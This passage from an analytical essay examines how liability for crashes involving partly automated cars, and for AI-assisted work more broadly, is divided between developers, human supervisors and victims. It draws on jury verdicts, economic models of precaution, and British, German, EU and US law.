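Companies have alternatives to relying on a supervisor. Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem. A plaintiff could use that decision to argue that other developers should have seen the danger. The plaintiff would not have to prove that those developers wanted a scapegoat, though proof of that motive could support punitive damages.

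### Who gets the blame and who pays

Awad and Levine expected jurors to be too lenient with carmakers when a driver and a car both fail, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed to make up for it. Jurors in the Hsu case did blame the driver's distraction and awarded her nothing. The Key Largo jurors also put most of the fault on the driver, but they assigned Tesla 33% of it and made the company liable for $243 million, about 74% of the total award.

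If those jurors had the same bias as participants in the first online study, and it added six percentage points to George McGee's share, Tesla would have owed about $8 million more in compensation without it. That is a large sum, but much smaller than the $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors had also heard experts explain how Autopilot's design could make drivers less attentive, much as Avery's better-informed participants had read about handoffs. Most participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone, whereas jurors deliberate. Deliberation could correct a first impression or, as Avery warns, make it more extreme.

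The crumple zone describes criminal cases better. After the Tempe and Gardena crashes, the companies settled, but only the people at the wheel got criminal records. The Tempe case also fits Elish's prediction that such blame forms soon after a widely publicised accident. Within days of Herzberg's death, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. The NTSB did not publish its full criticism of Uber's safety culture until more than a year and a half after the crash.

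It is easiest to separate who is blamed from who pays when the victim is a bystander. If the supervisor is hurt, any undeserved blame directly reduces the supervisor's own compensation.

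## How a liability rule changes what developers and supervisors do

A developer or supervisor who expects to be held liable for harm has a reason to prevent it. In 1970 Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. John Brown turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1973, and Steven Shavell later used similar models to compare strict liability with negligence.

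### The cheapest way to prevent a crash

In a simple version of the model, x is what the developer spends on precautions for each car. The cost to the supervisor of being careful is y, which includes effort and inconvenience as well as money. The probability of a crash, p(x, y), falls as either party takes more care, and a crash does harm H. Society wants the lowest value of

x + y + p(x, y)H

The last term is the expected harm, which is the probability of a crash multiplied by its cost. A precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected harm by more than it costs.

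A developer that bears only a share s of the harm instead tries to minimise x + s·p(x, y)H. It pays the full cost of each precaution but saves only its share of the harm prevented, so it may do too little. The supervisor, who bears the other 1 − s, may do too little for the same reason. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses a model of this kind to show that no fixed share between 0 and 1 gives both parties the full incentive to be careful.

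Suppose a partly automated car has a 2% chance, over its life, of a crash that does $1 million of harm to a bystander. The developer can install better driver monitoring for $4,000, which cuts the risk to 1%. The supervisor can pay extra attention, which takes effort worth $6,000 and cuts the risk to 1.2% without the monitoring or 0.7% with it.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Crash risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
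|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra attention only | $6,000 | 1.2% | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Monitoring only | $4,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Both | $10,000 | 0.7% | $7,000 | $17,000 |

Monitoring alone gives the lowest total cost. Adding attention would cost $6,000 and prevent only another $3,000 of harm. The developer is what Calabresi calls the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The simplest advice is to make the developer pay for the harm.

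The 2% risk in the example already assumes ordinary attention, so drivers still need to watch the road. The answer depends on the numbers. If extra attention cost only $2,000, taking both precautions would be best, at a total of $13,000.

### Fixed shares and findings of defect

The next table shows what each party would do under four rules, if both know the risks, can pay what they owe and care only about their own costs. It again uses the original $6,000 cost of attention.

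| Who pays for the harm | Developer | Supervisor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 33% developer, 67% supervisor | No monitoring: it would save $3,300 | No extra attention: it would save $5,360 | $20,000 |
| Supervisor pays everything | No monitoring: it would save nothing | Pays extra attention: it saves $8,000 | $18,000 |
| Developer pays everything | Installs monitoring: it saves $10,000 | No extra attention: it would save nothing | $14,000 |
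| Developer pays 33%, or nothing if it installed monitoring | Installs monitoring: it avoids paying $6,600 | No extra attention: it would save $3,000 | $14,000 |

The fixed split gives the worst result, even though both parties bear some liability, because each party's precaution would cost it more than it saves. Monitoring would cost the developer $4,000 and save it $3,300, while attention would cost the supervisor $6,000 and save $5,360.

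The 33% verdict against Tesla is closer to the last rule than to the fixed split, because a developer with a reasonable design owes nothing, even for the crashes that still happen. Under a fixed share, the developer compares the cost of monitoring with 33% of the harm that monitoring would prevent. If monitoring protects it from a finding of defect, it compares that cost with 33% of all the harm that would occur without monitoring. In the example, this doubles the developer's saving from $3,300 to $6,600.

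A real developer can't be sure that jurors will approve of its design. Ford's BlueCruise had a camera and road restrictions, and the NTSB still criticised how it worked. Suppose jurors would find a defect after 60% of crashes without monitoring and 25% of crashes with it. The developer would expect to pay $3,960 without monitoring and $825 with it. Monitoring would save the developer $3,135 but cost $4,000, so it would not install monitoring. If jurors found a defect after every crash, whatever the developer had done, the rule would be equivalent to the fixed split.

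Jurors can also demand too much. They might consider any car defective unless it had both the monitoring and a second camera that costs $2,500 but prevents only $500 of harm. The developer would buy both, because they together cost $6,500, less than the $6,600 it would owe without them, and $2,000 would be wasted. Kyle Logue argues in an article for the Cato Institute that negligence rules could produce the right amount of care in theory but do not in practice. He would make carmakers liable for crashes of every car, automated or not. Jurors would then not have to judge the design, but drivers could have less reason to be careful.

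Punitive damages make a bad design more expensive for the developer. In the Key Largo case, they raised what Tesla owed to about 1.9 times the plaintiffs' entire loss. Such awards are rare, but even a small chance of one can change a developer's decision. In the example with uncertain jurors, the developer was $865 short of having a reason to install monitoring. A 3% chance that a crash without monitoring would lead to punitive damages on the Key Largo scale would close that gap. Punitive damages can also deter too much. A developer that expected to pay 1.9 times the harm after every crash would spend $13,000 on a precaution that prevented only $7,000 of harm, or it might stop selling the system.

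### Supervisors who cannot pay

In the example, making the supervisor pay for everything had some effect only because the supervisor could afford to lose $1 million. A driver with $25,000 of insurance and no other assets cannot. Extra attention would reduce the payments made for that driver by an average of $200, too little to justify $6,000 worth of effort. The effort would be worthwhile only if the driver stood to lose at least $750,000. Insurance weakens the incentive further, because the insurer pays the claim and the driver notices only a higher premium.

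Drivers have other reasons to be careful, since they may be hurt in a crash or prosecuted after it. An employee who approves an AI agent's actions at a desk usually faces neither danger, though they could lose their job over a serious mistake.

The choice between several liability and joint and several liability also affects care. With the same 33/67 split and a supervisor who has only $25,000, a developer under several liability still pays 33% and leaves out the monitoring. Under joint and several liability, the developer must also cover what the supervisor cannot, which brings its bill to $975,000 per crash. Monitoring then saves it $9,750, so it spends the $4,000. If the supervisor could pay the full 67%, the developer would recover that share and again leave out the monitoring.

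### Buyers who would pay for safety

A developer may install a safety feature even without liability, because customers want it. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay for the guard, so the manufacturer will include it.

The same could happen with monitoring. A supervisor who had to pay the whole $1 million would save $10,000 if there were monitoring, so they would be willing to pay the developer $4,000 for it. The table of four rules shows what happens if the two do not make such a bargain. If they did, putting all the liability on a rich and well-informed supervisor would lead to monitoring after all.

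The bargain is much less likely when the car endangers a bystander and the buyer has little to lose. A buyer with only $25,000 at stake would save at most $250 from monitoring. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, point out that even a buyer with money may not pay for safety that protects other people, because the buyer can avoid liability by taking due care. Buyers have a stake in their own safety, and most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the Tesla's driver, but buyers won't pay to reduce that risk unless they know how large it is.

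Liability might help inform customers about safety. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that a human overseer's ability to catch errors can't be seen in an AI system's output and declines when the system performs well, so a provider can certify that oversight still works only by agreeing to pay if it fails. This resembles a warranty, in that a developer that accepts liability gives customers a reason to believe its safety claims. However, Bauer's model concerns penalties in contracts rather than accident law, and Bauer works for a compliance company.

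### Supervisors who relax when the developer pays

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If the developer pays for every crash, the supervisor has no financial reason to watch. This didn't raise the total cost in the original example, because extra attention cost more than it was worth. But if extra attention costs only $2,000, the supervisor still won't provide it, and the total cost is $14,000 instead of the lowest possible $13,000.

 

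Guerra and colleagues propose a rule called "manufacturer residual liability" to keep both developers and supervisors careful. A negligent supervisor pays for the harm, and so does a negligent victim. If neither was negligent, the developer pays, even if its product had no defect.

In Guerra and colleagues' model, the expected harm is (wz/r)·p·H. The variable w is how much the supervisor uses the machine, z is how much the victim does the activity that exposes them to it, r is the developer's spending on research, and H is the size of the harm. The probability p depends on how careful the supervisor and the victim are. The developer should keep spending until (wz/r²)·p·H = 1, when another dollar of research prevents one dollar of expected harm. Guerra and colleagues prove that their rule leads the developer to spend this amount and makes supervisors and victims take due care.

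The rule also works in the example where attention costs the supervisor $2,000. The supervisor stays attentive to avoid liability. The developer then expects to pay $12,000 without monitoring and $7,000 with it, so it spends $4,000 on monitoring to save $5,000. But this depends on supervisors responding to liability. The table compares total costs when they respond and when they stop watching despite being liable.

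| Rule | Supervisors respond to liability | Supervisors stop watching anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays everything | $14,000 (monitoring only) | $14,000 (monitoring only) |
| Developer pays 33%, or nothing if it installed monitoring | $14,000 (attention only) | $14,000 (monitoring only) |
| Negligent supervisor pays, otherwise developer | $13,000 (both) | $20,000 (neither) |

Residual liability gives the best result in the first column and the worst in the second. If supervisors keep lapsing and courts keep finding them negligent, the developer owes nothing and has no reason to help them stay attentive. The rule would probably have put the whole loss from the Key Largo crash on George McGee. Guerra and colleagues would leave malfunctions to ordinary product law, but the main complaints about Autopilot concerned its design.

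The choice between these rules therefore depends partly on how much control supervisors have over their attention. The threat of liability may stop someone from picking up a phone, but it probably does less to stop their mind from wandering after an hour of uneventful driving. Another assumption of the model is that better technology makes human care less useful. Driver monitoring doesn't fit this assumption, because it works by getting the human to take more care.

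Residual liability would give developers a strong reason to record supervisors' mistakes. Guerra and colleagues see this as an advantage because supervisors who know the machine is recording will be more careful. But a developer that chooses what to record might document the supervisor's lapses more thoroughly than its own software's errors. Guerra and Pi (2024) add in *Tort Law for Robots* that the most efficient rule depends on the stage of the technology, because the law has to encourage manufacturers to develop safer machines and users to adopt them.

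### When checking is worth the effort

In *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, Xiao (2026) models supervisors who choose how carefully to check an AI. A physician can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes and be right 90% of the time, or make an independent diagnosis in ten minutes and be right 95% of the time. The company running the service (the deployer) decides what share of the loss from a mistake the physician bears.

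An error causes a loss of 2,000 in the model's units, so the independent diagnosis prevents an average loss of 100. The physician's extra effort costs 60. Physicians therefore do the independent diagnosis only if they bear more than 60% of the loss. If an error caused a loss of 4,000, the threshold would fall to 30%.

The company does best by setting the physicians' share of liability at 40%, which leads them to just confirm what the AI suggests. This is partly because Xiao assumes that shifting liability to physicians is expensive. At a 60% share, the legal and administrative cost is 900 per physician per hour, more than four times the 200 it costs to employ one. Xiao chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than measuring them, so the 60% threshold is not a guide for real hospitals. But the model shows how a deployer could keep a human in the process without giving that person enough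 reason to check.

Other road users may also become less careful. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) simulates a game between human drivers, a manufacturer of self-driving cars and a lawmaker who sets the standard of care for each. As self-driving cars grow to about 70% of traffic, the manufacturer makes them more careful and human drivers take less care around them, but total crashes still fall. When the lawmaker is much stricter with the manufacturer than with drivers, the cars become very careful and drivers take advantage of this by driving less carefully.

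These drivers are in other cars and do not supervise the automation. Di and colleagues left out Levels 2 and 3 because modelling them would require a deep understanding of how people and machines interact. They also chose some of the numbers so that the game would have a single solution. Talley's *Automatorts* (2019) is more optimistic about existing law. It finds that several familiar negligence rules can deal efficiently with a mix of human and algorithmic drivers, though some states would need substantial reforms and all would have to rethink their standards of fault.

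### How much people use the system

A car that drives twice as far will have roughly twice as many crashes, even if everyone is careful. Negligence law does little to discourage the extra driving, because courts ask how carefully someone drove and rarely whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that escapes liability by installing monitoring likewise has no reason to care how many miles its customers drive.

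Under residual liability, the developer pays for crashes that are nobody's fault, so it would want customers to use the machine less or pay for the risk. Guerra and colleagues suggest a usage fee of (z/r)·p·H, which is the expected harm from each extra unit of use. A developer could charge this fee for a car because cars can easily record their mileage. Without a fee, people use the machine too much under this rule.

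Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, finds that when every car drives itself, holding each manufacturer liable for the harm its car does to the other owner leaves owners bearing the same loss as no liability at all. Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Each manufacturer pays the other car's owner $25,000 and recovers that amount from its own customer through a charge per mile. Each owner therefore receives $25,000 from one manufacturer and pays $25,000 to the other, which leaves the original $25,000 loss unchanged.

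As a result, owners buy too little safety. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 improvement prevents 0.025 crashes on average, which saves society $1,250 but saves the buyer only $625. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay damages to the state instead of to victims. Each owner would then bear their own loss and, through the mileage charge, the other owner's.

This result assumes that every crash involves two cars with equal losses and that buyers know how safe each car is. It does not apply when a car hits a pedestrian, because the manufacturer would then be liable for all the harm. Shavell's remedy also leaves victims to rely on their own insurance, and Guerra and colleagues object that people who receive no damages have little reason to sue.

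A liability rule can also have little effect on an AI developer that can raise its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The supplier may spend too little on safety because others receive some of the benefit. Making it liable for accidents barely changes this, because it charges the businesses higher fees to cover the cost. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

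Tsoy disagrees with Guerra and colleagues about whether holding the developer liable improves safety, largely because they make different assumptions about the developer's customers. In Tsoy's model, the customers are businesses that already bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay the supplier for a safer system. In Guerra and colleagues' model, customers can avoid liability by being careful and will not pay for a safer machine. Tsoy also considers only minor errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and does not model a human supervisor.

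### Whether liability has changed behaviour

Product liability lawsuits multiplied in the United States during the 1970s and 1980s. If they made products safer, accident rates should have fallen faster. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the research and found little sign of this:

- For small aircraft, manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had before.
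- For motor vehicles, John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988.
- For a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, lawsuits rose from an average of two a year to 217 a year within a decade, and the vaccine became no safer.

Graham also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Liability wasn't necessary for any of the improvements, though Graham thought it might have hastened some of them, partly because lawsuits attract bad publicity.

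These studies could easily miss a modest benefit. National accident figures include many accidents that no change to a product could have prevented, and nobody knows what would have happened without the lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell's explanation is that buyers and regulators were already pushing manufacturers to make widely sold products safe. Both pressures are weaker for partial automation. Bystanders do not choose the car that hits them, and the NTSB found in 2026 that there were still no federal guidelines for designing Level 2 systems. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability can help when markets and regulators both fail.

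Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability are disputed. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defended product liability in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, and Polinsky and Shavell stood by their doubts in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, a review published by the Cato Institute, finds that liability sometimes encourages new safety measures, but warns that a legal bias against unfamiliar risks could discourage products that are safer overall.

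The best evidence on moral hazard comes from small aircraft. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in safety at that age should come from the people who own and fly it. Helland and Tabarrok compared planes on either side of the age limit. After manufacturers' liability ended, owners flew less often and less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok reports that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%.

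This is good evidence that users respond when they can no longer sue a manufacturer, but some of the improvement came from flying less rather than more carefully. Pilots are trained, and they lost the right to compensation for their own injuries, which puts them in a different position from a driver who hits a bystander. The study also does not show whether manufacturers designed new planes less carefully once they knew their liability would end after 18 years.

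Recent changes in state law could provide a similar test for cars. Florida in 2023 and Louisiana in 2026 barred negligence claims by people who were mostly at fault, which gives drivers there more reason to be careful. Researchers could compare how drivers use partial automation before and after each change. They would learn less about developers, because a carmaker that sells the same software in every state has little reason to redesign it when one state changes its law.

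## Laws that settle the division in advance

Under the rules described so far, the parties learn how they will share a loss only when a jury decides or they settle. A legislature can instead decide beforehand who is legally responsible for the driving while a machine is in control. The victim then has less to prove, and drivers know before they set off whether they may look away from the road. Such a law has to define when the machine is in control and how it returns control to the driver.

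### Britain's two statutes

Britain has separate statutes for compensation and punishment after a crash. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it hurts, including the person in the driver's seat. Those injured do not have to show that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally responsible, which may be the carmaker.

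The Act changes little for a bystander injured by a careless driver. British drivers must already carry insurance with no upper limit for injuries to other people, so the driver's insurer would pay the victim in full anyway. The Act matters when the driver did nothing wrong, because the victim would otherwise have to sue the developer and prove a defect. It also helps injured drivers, who normally cannot claim on their own liability insurance. The insurer can reduce a payment if the victim was careless too, and it owes the driver nothing if the only cause of the accident was the driver's negligence in letting the car drive itself at the wrong time.

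To recover what it paid from the developer, the insurer still has to show that the developer was legally at fault or sold a defective car. The arguments over logs and designs that filled the Key Largo trial would therefore move to a second case, between the insurer and the developer. An insurer is better equipped for that case than a bereaved family, since it handles many claims about the same software and can afford experts. But if it decides that recovery isn't worth the cost, motorists bear the loss through their premiums and the developer has little financial reason to improve the car.

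The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with punishment. Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". This is a person who is in a position to control the car but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is on. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine that company or suspend the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives them false safety information.

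The authorisation also sets the boundary between human and machine. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must specify how the driver switches the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances it is meant to be used.

### A handover, step by step

Suppose the government has authorised a car to drive itself on motorways, and its driver is reading a book at 62 mph. The car needs the driver back before some roadworks, and it allows ten seconds for the change, a figure assumed here for illustration. The 2024 Act would apply as follows:

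1. The driver switches the feature on where the government has authorised it and becomes the user-in-charge.
2. The car breaks a temporary speed limit. The driver has committed no offence. The driver would still be guilty of being drunk or unlicensed, because the protection covers only how the car drives. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or leaving the car parked illegally.
3. The car issues a "transition demand", telling the driver to take control. The ten seconds that follow are the "transition period". The car travels about 900 feet in that time, and the driver remains protected.
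4. If the driver takes the wheel after six seconds, the law judges their driving from then on like anyone else's. But the car may already have put itself on course for a collision. The driver is then protected from the consequences unless their own driving after the handover fell below the standard of "a careful and competent driver".
5. If the ten seconds run out and the driver is still reading, the protection ends. Prosecutors can treat the driver like any other driver who made no attempt to control a car. The exception is a car that then fails to deal with the missed handover as its authorisation requires, for example by not stopping safely.

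Ten seconds would be ample time for most of the drivers in the takeover studies. More importantly, the driver's duty to take over begins only when the car demands it, so a driver who misses a hazard that the car never reported has committed no driving offence. With partial automation, the same driver would be the obvious person to charge.

Drivers who rely on this protection must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car mishandled a missed handover, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, both sides will need the car's record of when it issued the demand. After the crash in Katy, Texas, such data quickly undermined the driver's account, but a driver who is telling the truth will also depend on it.

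No British driver has this protection yet. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles, in the second half of 2027. Some parts came into force sooner, and companies have been able to apply for permits to run self-driving taxi and bus services since May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government consulted until September on the safety principles it will use to authorise vehicles. The draft principles aim for cars at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver.

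### Germany makes the keeper pay

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable to people the vehicle injures while in operation. The only general defence is force majeure. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. These rules apply to cars at every level of automation, and compulsory insurance covers the claims, so Germany did not need a new way to compensate bystanders when it legalised Level 3 driving in 2017. It did double the cap on strict liability for deaths and injuries in one crash to €10 million where automated driving caused the harm.

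The keeper's strict liability does not cover someone injured while driving the vehicle, so a Level 3 driver hurt by the car's error would generally have to claim against the manufacturer. In Britain, the insurer would pay that driver first.

Germany's 2017 law lets drivers turn away from the traffic while the system is on, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must do so when the car prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer do its job. If heavy rain begins that the system was not built to handle, and the car gives no warning, a British driver could keep reading and stay within the law. A German driver might be at fault, because someone reading a book would still notice a downpour. The German rule may prevent some crashes that the British rule would not, but it leaves drivers unsure how much attention is enough until a court decides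 after a crash.

In 2021 Germany allowed vehicles with no driver in approved areas. Each vehicle has a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. If the vehicle cannot continue safely, it must stop safely and call for help.

The German supervisor's job is much more realistic than the one Rafaela Vasquez had in Uber's test car. The supervisor gets an alert, usually has time to think because the vehicle is standing still, and has the authority to decide. The supervisor can still make a mistake, for instance by approving a manoeuvre after a hurried look at a poor camera image, and the keeper must carry insurance that covers this. The arrangement fails if the vehicle does not detect that it needs help, but then the supervisor has had no chance to act, so there is little basis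 for blaming them.

Japan also requires a Level 3 driver to respond and holds whoever runs the vehicle almost strictly liable. Since 2020, drivers there have been allowed to look at a screen while the system drives if they can take over immediately. In China, Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the driver pay first if the automated car is at fault, or the owner or manager if there is no driver. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. This helps the victim more than the driver, who has to fund the claim against the manufacturer.

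### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue the maker of any defective product, but it has not decided who counts as the driver of an automated car. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2024), covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Cars sold earlier stay under the old rules, which date from 1985, so the first judgments on automated driving under the new rules are probably years away.

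The directive counts software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which resembles Florida's consumer-expectation test. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which, under the directive's preamble, includes misuse that results when a machine's operator loses concentration. That would have helped the Key Largo plaintiffs, whose case depended on Tesla having foreseen that drivers would stop watching.

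A carmaker also remains responsible for software it can still update. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from an update within its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a carmaker learned in 2029 that drivers were getting around its lockouts by shifting into Park, it could not rely on having sold the car in 2027. But a later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a company can strengthen its alerts without conceding a defect.

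The most important rule for dividing liability, in Article 13, is that a company's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party also caused the harm. In the earlier example, a bystander loses $1 million and a jury would blame the developer for 30% and the driver for 70%. The developer pays $300,000 in Florida but owes the whole $1 million under the directive, and national law determines how much it can recover from the driver. Under the same rule, Tesla would have been liable for all $129 million of the compensation in the Key Largo case. It would still have owed much less than $243 million in total, because the directive provides no punitive damages.

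A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was careless. The directive sets no cut-off, so a driver who was 51% at fault would not automatically lose everything, as they would in Florida.

Article 13 may affect victims more than developers. European drivers usually carry far more than $25,000 of insurance, so a developer can often recover the driver's share. Article 13 therefore gives developers little more reason to install driver monitoring than several liability would.

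#### Getting at the evidence

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps with each of the disputes over data described earlier. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes the product was defective. A failure like the one the Key Largo judge sanctioned Tesla for would therefore help prove the defect itself.

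Disclosure cannot produce data that nobody recorded, such as the missing speed-limit settings in the Ford crashes, but another presumption may help. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A court must also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. A car that steers toward a barrier, as Walter Huang's did, is a good candidate for the malfunction presumption. The case is weaker when a Level 2 car does not brake for a parked vehicle, since the developer can answer that the system was never meant to brake for one. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

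Even making the claim plausible can be hard for a family like the one in the New Jersey crash, who at first had no public sign that automation was on.

#### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by December 9, 2026. By August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so and twelve others had drafts. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee endorsed a bill in November with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027, slightly after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline,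 a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

The national versions differ in ways that could matter for AI. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, found that Germany and eight other countries were keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Finland's draft had no such defence. The defence could help a developer whose AI behaves in a way that no test of the period would have revealed. It would do little for a carmaker accused of letting drivers lose concentration, because that problem has been known since at least 1983, when Bainbridge described it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden proposed easier conditions for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, which may conflict with the directive.

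The directive covers companies that make and supply products, so it does not help a victim sue a careless supervisor or deployer. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a person's fault and what an AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against supervisors therefore remain a matter of national law. The product liability directive also compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company could not use it to claim for a customer database that an AI agent had deleted.

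### American statutes and bills

Some American states have decided who counts as the driver of a self-driving car. In Florida, the automated driving system itself is the "operator" while it is on, even if a person is in the car. A 2017 Texas law made the system's owner the operator for the purpose of traffic laws. These statutes help the police decide whom to cite, but they contain no rule for dividing a victim's losses, and software cannot pay a judgment. They also cover only systems that do all the driving, so Florida's rule would not have applied to George McGee's Autopilot.

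Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of a driverless car that breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit. Losing a permit would cost a robotaxi company far more than an ordinary ticket, so the notices could be effective if the department acts on them.

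Congress has left the division of losses to the states. Under federal law, a carmaker that meets a federal safety standard can still be liable under state law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on self-driving cars, passed the House in 2017 but not the Senate. The bill mainly covered safety rules and testing, and it would have preserved ordinary liability claims. House members reused the name for a new bill in early 2026.

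Florida considered a more direct change in Senate Bill 1616, which, according to Electrek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, but its sponsor, Tom Leek, can file it again. Leek is tentatively in line to lead the state Senate after the 2030 elections. A lobbying firm recently registered to represent Tesla on liability for driver assistance.

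A limit of this kind would address the strongest part of the industry's complaint about the Key Largo verdict by making a developer's costs more predictable. But Florida already lets a developer pay only its own share. If a new law reduced that share and the driver had little insurance, an injured bystander would bear more of the loss. Britain and Germany can protect drivers without leaving victims to bear the loss, because an insurer pays the victim regardless.

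### What carmakers have promised

A carmaker can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would take full responsibility whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. At the time, Volvo was not selling such a car to the public, so the promise cost it nothing.

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022. The company accepted responsibility for the car's driving while the system was on, but the driver still had to take over when asked. When Drive Pilot reached California and Nevada, it worked only on suitable freeways at up to 40 mph, so the company's commitment mostly covered traffic jams, where crashes are less likely to be fatal.

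In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses caused by the self-parking feature of cars in China equipped with its God's Eye system, so owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. The promise did not cover driving on the road. Parking accidents usually cause minor damage, such as a dented door, and BYD can cover many of them for the cost of one serious injury.

These promises are useful evidence that a developer trusts its system, as Bauer's model of oversight would predict. They are less useful as legal rights. A buyer might be able to enforce one as part of the sale, but a pedestrian has no contract with the carmaker and may have trouble relying on a press statement. If a promise covers only the system's own mistakes, the carmaker can still argue that the driver responded too slowly.

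### The Level 2 label

None of the people prosecuted over the crashes in Tempe, Gardena, Philadelphia and Katy would have had the British Act's protection, because three were using Level 2 systems and Vasquez was supervising a system still in development. German law also allows drivers to look away only from Level 3 upward. Yet most of the evidence that people stop watching comes from partial automation, where they are still legally required to watch.

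The developer has a lot of control over whether its system counts as self-driving, because the SAE levels depend on the role it designed for the human. In Britain the government decides whether a car passes the self-driving test, but if a company never seeks authorisation, its customers remain responsible for the driving, however capable its software becomes.

The driver-monitoring example from the discussion of incentives gives a rough idea of how much a developer could save by labeling a car Level 2 instead of Level 3. With monitoring, the car was expected to cause $10,000 of harm over its life, and a law that made the developer of a Level 3 car bear all of that harm would leave it expecting to pay the full amount. If the developer sold the same car as Level 2, and jurors found a defect after 25% of crashes and gave it 33% of the fault each time, it would expect to pay $825. Choosing Level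 2 would save it $9,175 per car, so it would offer Level 3 only if buyers would pay at least that much more to be allowed to look away.

This overstates what developers save by staying at Level 2, because no law described here makes the developer pay for every crash, and a car that nobody has to watch would need to be safer. Developers have other reasons for staying at Level 2. Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the S-Class it revised in early 2026 and promoted a Level 2 system for city streets instead, citing high costs and weak demand rather than liability. The Level 2 label is also often correct, and a law that pushed developers to label a system Level 3 when it cannot handle the road alone would put people in danger.

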